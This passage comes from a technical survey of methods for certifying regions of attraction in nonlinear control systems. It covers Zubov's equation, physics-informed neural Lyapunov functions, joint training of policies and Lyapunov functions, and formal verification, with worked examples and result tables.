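With α = 2 this is W = x², and Ψ = 2x². Then Ẇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), as the equation requires, and W reaches 1 at ±1, the two ends of the region of attraction. The value of α affects how W meets the constant 1 outside this region. For α = 1 the slope of W is infinite at ±1, for α = 2 there is a kink, and for α = 4 the join is smooth. Liu and colleagues therefore work with viscosity solutions, a standard notion of solution that allows kinks, and prove that W is the only continuous viscosity solution with the right boundary values.

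The planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y has an explicit solution. Here y(t) = ye^(−t), and 1/x obeys a linear equation, so

x(t) = xe^(−t) / (1 − xy + xy e^(−2t)).

If xy < 1, the denominator stays positive and the state converges. If xy > 1, the denominator reaches zero in finite time. From (1.1, 1.1) the state runs off to infinity at about t = 0.88. Integrating x(t)² + y(t)² for xy < 1 gives

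V(x, y) = y²/2 + x²/(2(1 − xy)).

Along trajectories, the rate of change of V is exactly −(x² + y²), and V tends to infinity at the hyperbola xy = 1. So W = 1 − e^(−V), set to 1 on and beyond the hyperbola, is below 1 exactly where xy < 1. At (1.1, 0.65), V is 2.33 and decreasing, although the squared distance from the origin increases at first.

Squashing V causes numerical problems. In double-precision arithmetic, 1 − e^(−V) rounds to 1 once V exceeds about 37. At (100, −100) V is about 5,000, so a computer would place this state outside the region. With α = 0.001, its W becomes 0.993, but a state at distance 0.1 from the origin then has a W of only about 0.000005. A single function has to represent both values, and an approximation error that is small compared with the first can be much larger than the second.

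### Series, rational functions and grids

Explicit solutions like these are rare. For systems whose right-hand sides are power series, Zubov's own procedure also writes the solution as a power series and finds its terms degree by degree. In the planar example this amounts to expanding 1/(1 − xy):

V = y²/2 + (x²/2)(1 + xy + x²y² + …).

The series converges only for |xy| < 1, so it diverges at (100, −100) although the system converges from there.

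Vannelli and Vidyasagar used ratios of polynomials instead. A maximal Lyapunov function must go to infinity at the boundary. A polynomial can't do this at a finite state, but a ratio can where its denominator is zero. The exact V for the planar system is such a ratio, with denominator 2(1 − xy).

Later methods solve the equation numerically. Camilli and colleagues extend it to systems with unknown disturbances, where V becomes the largest total cost over all disturbances, and to systems with a free control input, where V becomes the smallest total cost over all inputs. They compute the solution on a grid, which limits the method to a few state variables. With a hundred grid points per axis, two variables need 10,000 points and ten need 10²⁰. Giesl and Hafstein use meshless collocation, which needs no regular grid. It builds the solution from bump-shaped functions and makes the equation hold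 at scattered points, but a large region in many dimensions still needs a great many points.

### Training a network on the equation

A neural network can also represent the function W. In *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, Kang, Sun and Xu (2021) simulated trajectories from many starting states, computed W at each starting state, and fitted a network to the results. They did not use Zubov's equation in training or verify the network.

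Liu and colleagues put the equation itself into the loss, which makes the network W_N a physics-informed neural network, the usual term for one that learns to satisfy a differential equation. At each training state they compute the residual

∇W_N · f + Ψ(1 − W_N),

which is zero for an exact solution, and penalize its square. This needs no simulation, only f and the gradient of the network. It is not enough alone, however, because the constant function W = 1 also has zero residual everywhere. Further terms in the loss therefore push W_N towards 0 at the equilibrium, between two bounds of quadratic type close to it, and towards 1 at states known to lie outside the region.

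The last term compares W_N with simulated values, which Liu and colleagues computed by integrating the system together with an extra variable that accumulates the cost. For the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, they stopped integrating when the state came within 0.001 of the equilibrium or the accumulated cost reached 200, and then set W = tanh(0.1V).

Liu and colleagues compared training on the residual, on simulated values, and on both for this oscillator, using 90,000 training states. For a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, training on 90,000 simulated values alone gave a certified region covering 95.0 percent of the region of attraction. Training on the residual alone gave 93.4 percent, and combining it with just 900 simulated values gave 96.3 percent. The combination also gave the largest certified region for two other network sizes, in one case by only a quarter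 of a percentage point. Such small differences mean little because the paper gives one figure per setting, but the combination clearly needs less simulation.

W is defined on both sides of the boundary, so the training box can contain the whole region of attraction. Someone who trains V on the decrease condition must first choose a set on which that condition can hold, which already requires some knowledge of the region. (Zubov's equation can also guide the choice of training states when an engineer trains a policy and V together.)

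### From an approximate solution to a proof

Suppose training on the scalar example returns 0.99x² instead of x². The residual is only 0.02x², but the set where this function is below 1 extends to |x| = 1.005, so it includes states such as 1.003 from which the system diverges. An approximation error of any size can cause this, because the true W is exactly 1 outside the region and a network's values there will fall slightly below 1 in places.

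Liu and colleagues prove that a function with a small residual and small boundary errors is close to W. The theorem requires the residual to be small at every state outside a small ball around the equilibrium, but training measures only its average over a finite sample. Even a proof that the function is close to W would not establish the decrease condition, because that condition involves the function's gradient.

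The decrease condition is easiest to violate near the equilibrium, where the required rate of decrease goes to zero. With Ψ ≈ 0.1|x|², W should fall at a rate of only 0.00001 when |x| = 0.01. If the network's gradient at the origin is wrong by 0.001, the error in Ẇ is about 0.001|f(x)|. When |f(x)| is about |x|, this error is as large as the required decrease at |x| = 0.01, and larger than it closer to the equilibrium.

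Liu and colleagues therefore use the linearization there. They write the system as x' = Ax + g(x), where g contains the nonlinear remainder, and take the quadratic V_P = xᵀPx that belongs to A, with Q the identity. V_P decreases wherever 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|², for a constant r just below 1. Both sides of this inequality vanish at the origin, and their solver, dReal, allows for small numerical errors, so it tends to report false violations close to the origin. The mean value theorem leads to a condition without this defect. Let Dg be the matrix of partial derivatives of g. It is enough that

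2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout an ellipsoid V_P ≤ c. The left-hand side is zero at the origin and the right-hand side is nearly 1, so there is plenty of room for numerical error.

However, this condition can certify a smaller region. For the planar example, P is half the identity, and the largest value of the left-hand side on a disc of radius R is 4R²/√3. The condition therefore proves convergence from a disc of radius 0.66, about half the 1.24 that V_P could certify. For some systems the region is no smaller. Liu and colleagues apply the condition to an inverted pendulum with a linear policy, where it holds at every state, and dReal proved global stability in under a millisecond.

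The network only has to bring trajectories into the ellipsoid. Choose levels c₁ < c₂, a small ε > 0 and a box on which to check W_N. The proof needs three facts:

1. Wherever c₁ ≤ W_N ≤ c₂ in the box, Ẇ_N ≤ −ε.
2. Wherever W_N ≤ c₁ in the box, V_P ≤ c.
3. The set W_N ≤ c₂ does not touch the sides of the box.

A trajectory that starts in the set W_N ≤ c₂ cannot leave it before reaching the ellipsoid, because W_N decreases along trajectories at the set's boundary and the set does not touch the sides of the box. Within time (c₂ − c₁)/ε, the trajectory reaches the set W_N ≤ c₁, which lies inside the ellipsoid, and from there V_P proves convergence. None of the three conditions involves Zubov's equation, so bad training can shrink the certified region or leave nothing to certify, but it cannot produce a false proof. For the function 0.99x², the conditions hold at every level c₂ below 0.99 and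 fail at 0.99 and above, so the certified sets together cover the whole interval between −1 and 1.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides the whole procedure as a Python tool. The tool first finds the ellipsoid from the linearization, then uses the same V_P to find a larger ellipsoid from which trajectories reach the first one. The larger ellipsoid gives the network a larger target and keeps the network's part of the proof away from the equilibrium. The tool then searches for the highest level c₂ that the solver can confirm.

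### How much of the region the method recovers

Liu and colleagues compared their certified regions with those from degree-six SOS polynomials. Their networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and they ran everything on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor. The parameter μ controls how stiff the Van der Pol oscillator is, and the two-machine model describes a pair of generators in a power grid.

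| System | Region covered, network | Region covered, SOS | Level c₂ | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 95.64% | 94.17% | 0.898 | 494 s | 973 s |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.12% | 70.88% | 0.640 | 502 s | 442 s |
| Two-machine power system | 82.52% | 18.53% | 0.742 | 473 s | 3,375 s |

The two methods perform about equally well on the mild oscillator, and the network's advantage is clearer on the stiffer one. The gap is largest on the power system, but it partly reflects how Liu and colleagues set up the comparison. For the SOS search, they replaced the model's sine with a Taylor polynomial instead of using the exact substitution with sin θ and cos θ. They report that a higher degree did not seem to help, but an exact polynomial model might have. They also tried the rational function that Vannelli and Vidyasagar had published for this system. Its region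 was even smaller than the SOS one, and dReal could not confirm it.

In theory the level c₂ could come arbitrarily close to 1, but the levels reached are well below that because networks small enough for dReal to handle are less accurate. In the 2023 experiments on the mild oscillator, replacing two layers of 30 neurons with three layers of ten raised the coverage from 94.2 to 96.3 percent and the verification time from 14 minutes to almost seven hours.

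More state variables make this worse. On a ten-variable test system, Liu and colleagues could verify only a very simple network, and it certified a smaller region than V_P did. However, they certified a region for a chain of ten weakly coupled Van der Pol oscillators, which has 20 variables. They trained a small network for each oscillator and bounded how strongly the others can disturb it. Verification took 13 hours, and the approach depends on the system splitting into weakly coupled parts.

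### Discrete time and states to avoid

For a system that jumps from x to f(x), the total cost is a sum, and V(x) equals the cost at x plus V(f(x)). With W = 1 − e^(−V) this becomes

W(x) − W(f(x)) = ξ(x)(1 − W(f(x))),

where ξ = 1 − e^(−cost). The map x → x², for instance, converges to 0 exactly when |x| < 1. With the cost ln(1 + x²), the solution on that interval is again W = x².

Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, also use this equation to keep trajectories away from forbidden states. They make the cost infinite at those states, so W is 1 for every starting state whose trajectory touches one. W is then below 1 at exactly the states from which the system converges safely. They prove that the equation has only one bounded solution that is zero and continuous at the equilibrium. Their loss needs no gradient of W_N with respect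 to the state, since the equation only compares the values of W at x and f(x). To prevent the saturation described above, they rescale the cost so that the largest finite total cost in the training data is about 40.

The proof follows the same plan as in continuous time, but also requires f(x) to stay in the box. Serry and colleagues certified safe regions for discretized versions of the oscillator and the two-machine system with circular obstacles. They also certified a region for a four-variable power system without obstacles, using the verifier α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor. dReal had not finished on that system after seven days.

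*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) handles safety in continuous time by imposing boundary conditions on the safe set. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) extends the discrete-time approach to systems with disturbances.

### Networks anchored at the equilibrium

The separate proof near the equilibrium assumes that the linearization is stable. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, removes this assumption for systems whose lowest-order terms form a stable homogeneous system. The method starts from a homogeneous Lyapunov function V₀ for those terms and multiplies it by a correction:

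H(x) = V₀(x) exp(N(x) − N(0)), W = tanh H,

where N is an ordinary network with tanh units. Since the exponential is positive, H is zero only at the equilibrium, whatever the network's weights. It also decreases close to the equilibrium for all weights. Its rate of change is the exponential times V̇₀ + V₀(∇N · f), and the second term shrinks faster than the first as x approaches 0. With a stable linearization, for example, the first term is of the order of |x|² and the second of the order of |x|³.

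Liu proves that such networks can approximate a maximal Lyapunov function and its gradient arbitrarily closely on any bounded sublevel set, while still decreasing along trajectories everywhere on that set except at the equilibrium. A sequence of these networks has nested invariant sets whose union is the region of attraction. Some costs give a total that is unsuitable to approximate. For x' = −x − x⁵ and the cost x², the total is ½ arctan(x²), which stays below π/4 although the region of attraction is the whole line, so its sublevel sets stop being bounded at that level. Liu avoids this by using a cost at least proportional to 1 + |f(x)|² far from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the cost is the rate at which V₀ falls, so the total there is exactly V₀.

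The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that a verifier can verify it. Liu verified two planar examples. One is the two-machine system, where dReal took 1,045 seconds on 48 parallel jobs and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a graphics processor. The other takes the cubic system that Liu and Fitzsimmons proved has no polynomial Lyapunov function and adds higher-order terms that push outward. Both verifiers confirmed a region of attraction for this modified system within a few minutes.

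For the ten-variable system, Liu could only test the conditions on samples. About half of roughly a million random states fell in the proposed region, and the decrease condition held with a margin at all of those. This makes it very likely that fewer than about six in a million states drawn this way violate the condition. Liu presents the result as numerical evidence rather than a certificate.

### Rotations

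The orientation of a satellite or a drone is a rotation matrix, and rotations form a curved space where the usual coordinates do not apply. In *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)*, Akhtar and Barreau (2026) adapt the method to SO(n), the group of rotations in n dimensions. They feed the network the angular velocity and the matrix logarithm of the rotation, which for a rotation in the plane is its angle. They exclude half-turns because the logarithm is ambiguous there. They also derive formulas for the logarithm's derivative, which is needed to compute the residual but is not provided by standard machine-learning software.

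Akhtar and Barreau tested only the simplest case, a rotation in the plane with one angle and one velocity. Their proposed region covers 64.3 percent of the region of attraction. They checked the decrease condition only at sampled points, so the learned function has not been proven to be a Lyapunov function.

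## Training a neural Lyapunov function

The networks in the previous section approximate the solution of Zubov's equation. Most neural methods train V to satisfy only the Lyapunov conditions, which is a weaker requirement. Many train the policy at the same time, because a small change to the policy can make V fall at a state where it used to rise.

### The training loop

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

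1. Choose a formula for V and one for the policy, each with a neural network inside.
2. Sample states from a training box around the equilibrium.
3. Compute a loss that penalizes violations of the Lyapunov conditions at the samples, and reduce it by gradient descent.
4. Search the whole box for counterexamples, meaning states that violate the conditions.
5. Add the counterexamples to the samples and train again.
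6. Stop when a verifier proves that there are none left.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, call their loss the Lyapunov risk:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The sum runs over N sampled states. V̇ = ∇V · f depends on the weights of both V and the policy, so gradient descent can adjust both. Every Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the constant V = 0. The search for counterexamples would reject V = 0, but moving away from it during training would not lower the loss.

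A margin fixes this. For discrete-time systems, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

β max(0, ρ min(|x|, κ) − V(x)) + max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ).

The first term is zero only if V grows at least in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, up to a distance κ. The second requires V to fall by δ at every step, which is impossible where V is below δ. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by requiring V to fall by a fixed fraction of its current value.

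The planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y illustrates the loop with a single trainable parameter, k. Take V = (x² + ky²)/2 on the box where both coordinates lie between −1.2 and 1.2, and start with k = 1. Then V̇ = −x² + 2x³y − ky², and the worst violation is V̇ = 1.27 at the corner (1.2, 1.2). Raising k to 1.88 makes V̇ zero there, but V still increases at (1.2, 0.92). Raising k again to make V̇ zero at that point gives k = 2.056, and the next counterexample gives 2.073. These values approach 1.2⁴ = 2.0736 but never reach it, so the loop never stops. If training instead requires V̇ ≤ −0.05 at each counterexample, k reaches 2.12 after two rounds and no counterexample remains.

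### Choosing the form of V

Subtracting the network's value at the equilibrium, V(x) = g(x) − g(0), makes V zero there. Making V positive everywhere else is harder. Dai and colleagues use piecewise linear networks, and the equilibrium usually lies in the interior of one of the linear pieces. V is linear on that piece, so it cannot be positive on both sides of the equilibrium. They therefore add the term |Rx|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, where R is a trainable matrix that their formula keeps at full rank. A large enough R makes V positive near the equilibrium. V could still be negative farther away, so they also check positivity with a verifier.

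Other designs are positive whatever the weights. The simplest clips the network and then adds a norm:

V = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|₁.

An input-convex network uses the same formula, but the weights between its layers are nonnegative, which makes V convex. This limits the regions it can certify, because the sublevel sets of a convex function are convex. In the planar example, the states (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2) both converge, but their midpoint (1.2, 1.2) does not, so no convex V can certify both.

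In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) define V as the squared length of a network's output vector. V is positive away from the equilibrium if no layer maps a nonzero vector to zero. They ensure this by making each layer at least as wide as the one before it and including a positive definite block GᵀG + εI in each weight matrix.

A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network also squares an output, V = |G(x) − G(0)|²/2, but controls how much G can stretch or shrink distances:

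μ|x − y| ≤ |G(x) − G(y)| ≤ ν|x − y|.

Hence V lies between μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2, and a sublevel set extends at most ν/μ times as far in one direction as in any other. Wherever the gradient of V exists, its length is at least μ√(2V), so it is zero only at the equilibrium. This helps in continuous time because V̇ is zero wherever the gradient is zero. *PolarNet* (2026) introduces another network with a single critical point and calls it the first such architecture for learning Lyapunov functions, although Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks also have a single critical point.

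Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms of V on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path. They first trained the policy to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear policy that minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearized system. They then trained V for this policy, and finally both together, except that they kept the quadratic V = xᵀPx fixed while training the policy. After certifying a region in the training box, they checked successive rings outside the box, without retraining, until a check failed. The table gives the mean certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion.

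| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path, before | Path, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Fixed quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex network, 1-norm term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Input-convex network, squared-norm term | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Clipped network, 1-norm term | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

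Positivity by construction did not help much by itself. The clipped network is positive by construction but did worse than the plain network in every column. The fixed quadratic beat every network except the Polyak-Łojasiewicz one, and it beat that one too on the expanded path-tracking region. The shape of the sublevel sets seems to matter more. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν/μ, the smallest ratio they tried, 2, gave the largest region on both systems, though they made only one run per setting. Nearly round sets may do well here partly because the tasks are easy. For example, the pendulum's motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

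### The correct action at the equilibrium

If the policy is a network, the target state need not be an equilibrium at all. Let x* be the target and u* the action that keeps the system there. If the policy outputs anything else at x*, the state moves away, and V must rise from its minimum. Dai and colleagues build the correct action into the policy:

π(x) = clamp(N(x) − N(x*) + u*).

Here N is a network, and the clamp cuts the result off at the limits of the motor. At x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, an earlier work by the group that wrote the α,β-CROWN tutorial, use a smooth version for actions between −c and c:

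π(x) = c tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + artanh(u*/c)).

Li and colleagues found that two earlier continuous-time methods had failed to ensure this. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, but the policy in Chang and colleagues' published code has no constant term and outputs zero when the vehicle is exactly on the path, so the vehicle would drive straight off it. The same code is correct for the pendulum, where u* is zero. The method that Wang and Fazlyab published in 2024 does nothing to make the policy output the correct action at the target. One of their released policies controls a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line. With the mass at rest on the target, the policy applies a force of 0.3733 instead of zero. Their policy for the Van der Pol oscillator outputs −0.0633 at the target, where it should also output zero. In these cases the target is not an equilibrium,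 so the claimed guarantee of convergence to it is unsound.

The check in Chang and colleagues' method could not have caught the error, because it excludes a small ball around the equilibrium to avoid numerical trouble. Li and colleagues also exclude a small set, the states where V is at most some c₁, since their V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium. They prove that trajectories enter this set in finite time and stay there. In their reported examples, the set makes up less than 0.1 percent of the region. Convergence to the equilibrium itself would still need a separate proof near it, such as the one from the linearization. Ledesma Martin and Pauli likewise exclude a neighborhood of the equilibrium and note that their check does not establish asymptotic stability.

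### From a fixed policy to joint training

Richards and colleagues worked with a fixed policy and trained only V. They treated the region of attraction as a classification problem, in which a state x has the label y = 1 inside the region and y = −1 outside. For a chosen level c, the loss at x is

max(0, −y(c − V(x))) + λ ((y + 1)/2) max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x)).

The first term penalizes a state on the wrong side of the level set. The second penalizes an increase in V, but only for states labelled as inside.

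The true labels are unknown at the start, so Richards and colleagues estimated them, starting from a small certified sublevel set. They sampled states from a slightly larger sublevel set, simulated them forward, and labelled a state as inside the region of attraction if its trajectory reached the certified set. Then they retrained V and certified the largest sublevel set they could. On a simulated pendulum with a linear policy, the certified set covered most of the region of attraction after repeated rounds. The method does not guarantee that the certified set grows, and the certified level went down in some rounds.

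Chang and colleagues also trained the policy and used a solver to find counterexamples. They initialized V with random weights and the policy with the LQR solution, because training rarely succeeded from a random policy. The policies they trained were almost always linear, so most of the flexibility was in V. They report regions 300 to 600 percent larger than those from LQR on four systems with up to six states. For two of the four, a ducted fan and a two-link robot, they slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

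Dai and colleagues trained a nonlinear policy network and replaced the equations of motion with another network. All the functions involved were then piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) could find the state that most violated the Lyapunov conditions. They compared two ways of using this state. The first adds it to the training set along with other counterexamples. The second differentiates the largest violation with respect to the weights and reduces it directly, without a training set.

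| System | States | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

They suspect that the first method overfits. A few counterexamples represent a plane well enough, but not a 12-dimensional space. However, they call the comparison inconclusive, and it includes only three runs on the largest system.

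In simulations of the planar quadrotor from 10,000 random states, the trained policy reached the target from 9,996 and the LQR policy from 8,078. But the certificates hold only for the learned model of the dynamics. For the 12-state quadrotor, this model was fairly inaccurate because a more accurate one would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the true equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor still reached the target.

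Dai and colleagues also required V to decrease on the whole training box, even though the certificate covers only a sublevel set inside it. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) enforce the decrease only on the region they want to certify, so V can rise elsewhere. They search for counterexamples with gradient steps, which take little compute, and run a verifier only after training. They also give the first formal guarantees for neural policies that receive only some measurements of the state, with a second network to estimate the rest. One of their examples is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it still at more than about 19 degrees from upright.

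Shi and colleagues (2024) use the verifier during training as well, a method known as certified training. As described in the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, the method divides the training box into smaller boxes Bᵢ, and for each one the verifier computes a lower bound gᵢ on the margin by which the condition holds throughout Bᵢ. The loss is the average of max(0, −gᵢ), so it reaches zero only when the condition is verified at every state in the training box, not just at the samples. Gradient descent can reduce this loss because the bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights. If a bound stays negative, the method splits that box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter. On the planar quadrotor, networks trained this way were five times faster to verify than those trained with counterexamples alone.

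### How training fails

During training, the sublevel set of V can shrink towards the equilibrium while the loss improves. In one benchmark of Li and colleagues, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the region they found fills less than 1 percent of the final training box. Almost all random samples therefore lie outside the region, and a loss that pushes V towards 1 at these states is low on average even if V is close to 1 nearly everywhere. Sampling only inside the set would prevent this, but then nothing in the data would make the set grow.

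A second failure is that counterexamples keep returning. The loss drops almost to zero in each round, then jumps when new counterexamples are added. On the planar quadrotor, Dai and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate wildly when they added counterexamples to the training set, but fall steadily when they reduced the largest violation directly. The cause may be a missing margin, as in the planar example, or a starting policy so poor that counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Sometimes no Lyapunov function exists on the chosen region. In the scalar system x' = −x + x³, x = 1 is an equilibrium, so V̇ is zero there for every V, and a search for counterexamples on the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 will return this state however long training continues.

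The training box can also limit the certified region. In the planar example with k = 2.12, the largest sublevel set that fits in the box has an area of about 3.1 and touches the sides at x = ±1.2. For the same V, the earlier sum-of-squares calculation gave an ellipse of area 4.84, extending to x = ±1.50. A certified region that touches the side of the box is a sign that the box is too small. Another sign is that simulated trajectories starting outside the box converge, as Dai and colleagues observed for their pendulum. But a box that is too large brings back the other two problems.

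### Training in two stages

Li and colleagues designed their method around how to choose the samples and the training box. The method has two stages: the first finds a policy that mostly works and a rough estimate of its region of attraction, and the second removes counterexamples. They write V as a sigmoid of a network, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and train it in the first stage to resemble a Zubov function. The sublevel set V ≤ c, with c slightly below 1, is then the current estimate of the region.

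This estimate guides the sampling. Starting from random states, gradient steps move one batch into the set V ≤ c and another to states where V is as close to 1 as possible. Each training round thus includes states from both sides of the boundary, however small the region is compared with the box.

The training box starts small and grows with the estimated region. At intervals, the method simulates trajectories from this region and keeps those that converge. It resizes the box to contain every state these trajectories pass through, including any overshoot, and then enlarges it slightly. If no trajectory converges for many rounds, the user has to enlarge the box by hand. For the double integrator, the box grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

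Computing target values for V by simulation means following each trajectory until it converges. Li and colleagues stop after a short time T and use the network's own value for the rest:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ |x(t)|ᵖ dt + artanh W(x(T))).

The equation holds exactly for the true W, because the total future cost is the cost up to time T plus the cost from x(T) onwards. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming uses the same decomposition. Early targets are inaccurate because they depend on an untrained network, but even T = 0.01 seconds helped in practice.

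The first-stage loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the squared residual of Zubov's equation, which adjusts V but not the policy;
- the squared difference between V(x) and the target above;
- the average of V̇ with V held fixed, which trains the policy to choose actions that make V fall quickly;
- a penalty on V(0) if it exceeds a small threshold;
- the average of (V − 1)² on the boundary of a box twice as large as the training box, which discourages the policy from sending trajectories that far out.

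A small weight on the residual worked best. Li and colleagues suspect that a larger one makes the optimization harder and interferes with the other terms.

The second stage uses gradient steps to search for states with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c where V rises. Training then lowers V̇ at the worst of these states. Two further loss terms keep V near its first-stage values at the equilibrium and close to 1 on the boundary of the box. The two stages together took about 22 minutes for the double integrator, two hours for the cartpole and five hours for the planar quadrotor.

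### How large the regions are

Li and colleagues compared their two-stage method with three earlier ones, including those of Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, and ran each five times. The table gives the mean volume of the region for the two-stage method and for the best earlier method, along with the share of runs in which the earlier method succeeded. The two-stage method succeeded in every run, judged by the type of check in the last column.

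| System | States | Best earlier volume | Earlier success | Two-stage volume | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 20.2 | 80% | 57.6 | formal |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 60% | 303 | formal |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 80% | 2,947 | formal |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 40% | 1,169 | formal |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 24.1 | 100% | 122 | formal |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 14.9 | 100% | 73.8 | formal |
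| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 20% | 306 | formal |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 80% | 19,100 | gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 80% | 6.64 million | gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | – | 43,100 | gradient search |
| Quadrotor | 12 | none | – | 1.17 billion | simulation |

The largest volume ratios correspond to much smaller ratios of length, because volume grows as a power of length. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, the same increase as stretching a region by a factor of 7.3 along each of its six axes. The corresponding factor is 4.3 for the cartpole and 2.5 for the pendulum with the strong motor. The systems compared are also not quite identical, because the earlier methods work in discrete time and the new one works in continuous time.

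The regions for systems with six or more states are not certified. For the three six-state systems, a strong gradient search found no violation, but this does not prove that none exists. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues also proved formally that trajectories starting in the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 remain there, but not that they converge. For the 12-state quadrotor, they simulated more than a million trajectories from the proposed region and all of them converged, so the share of starting states that fail is very likely below about three in a million. But longer searches found states where V rises, so this V is not a Lyapunov function on the whole region.

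Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing some and retraining on the cartpole and the planar quadrotor. When they replaced the two guided batches with random sampling, no run passed any check, not even simulation. The same happened when they skipped the first stage and trained on counterexamples from the start. With the first stage alone, every run passed the simulation test, but none passed the gradient search or formal verification. These policies steered the simulated trajectories to the target, but their V still rose at some states along the way. All the variants kept the growing box, so the experiment does not show how much the box contributes.

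## Checking the conditions at every state

A trained V that has passed a million random tests is still only a candidate, because it could rise at some state between the tested ones. Samples amount to a proof only together with a bound on how fast the tested quantity can change from one state to the next. For the scalar system x' = −x + x³ with V = x², the decrease condition is

−V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴ > 0.

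Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the slope of this polynomial is never steeper than 2.24. If we divide the interval into forty equal cells and evaluate the polynomial at the centre of each, the smallest value is 0.0239, at x = 0.11. Every state is within 0.01 of the centre of its cell, so the polynomial can fall at most 0.0224 below its value there and stays positive. This proves the condition on the whole interval, which even a million samples could not do without a bound on the slope.

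The same grid in ten dimensions would have about 10¹⁶ points. Verifiers rely on the same principle, but they bound the function over a whole box of states at once and subdivide the box only where the bound is too weak.

### The statements to check

A verifier typically works on a box, meaning one interval for each state variable, but the region to certify is a sublevel set of V. One could require V to decrease on the entire box and then look for the largest sublevel set inside it. Li and colleagues warn in their α,β-CROWN tutorial that this is likely to fail even when V is valid on the sublevel set. They write the sublevel set into the condition instead. In discrete time, with a box B, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, every x in B must satisfy

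V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x) ∈ B.

States where V is at least ρ pass the check automatically. From any other state in the box, the next state has a lower V and is again in the box, so the same holds at every later step and V shrinks towards zero. This assumes that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, which the form of V can guarantee or the verifier can check separately.

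Continuous time requires two statements, with levels c₁ < c₂:

- for every x in B: V(x) < c₁, or V(x) > c₂, or ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x);
- for every x on the surface of B: V(x) > c₂, or f(x) · n(x) ≤ 0, where n(x) points straight out of the box.

The second statement keeps trajectories from leaving through the sides of the box. It is easy to check because only one component of the velocity matters on each side. On the right side of a planar box, for example, it requires x' ≤ 0 wherever V ≤ c₂.

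This clause also permits larger regions, because the sublevel set no longer has to fit inside the box. For the planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y, the function V = x²/10 + y² used earlier decreases throughout the box with sides at ±1.5, except at the origin. Its largest sublevel set inside the box, V ≤ 0.225, has an area of 2.24. At x = 1.5 the horizontal velocity is −1.5 + 4.5y, so the state moves inward or along the side whenever y ≤ 1/3. The set V ≤ 1/3 meets that side only where y is between −0.33 and 0.33, so it satisfies this condition. By symmetry, the same is true on the left side. The part of the set inside the box is therefore a certified region, with an area of 3.02.

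Ledesma Martin and Pauli handle the sides of the box differently. They surround it with a larger box that contains every state reachable from it in one step, and find the smallest value c* of V in the gap between the two boxes. As long as V decreases, a trajectory in the inner box with V below c* can't land in the gap, so every level below c* is safe.

### One check by hand

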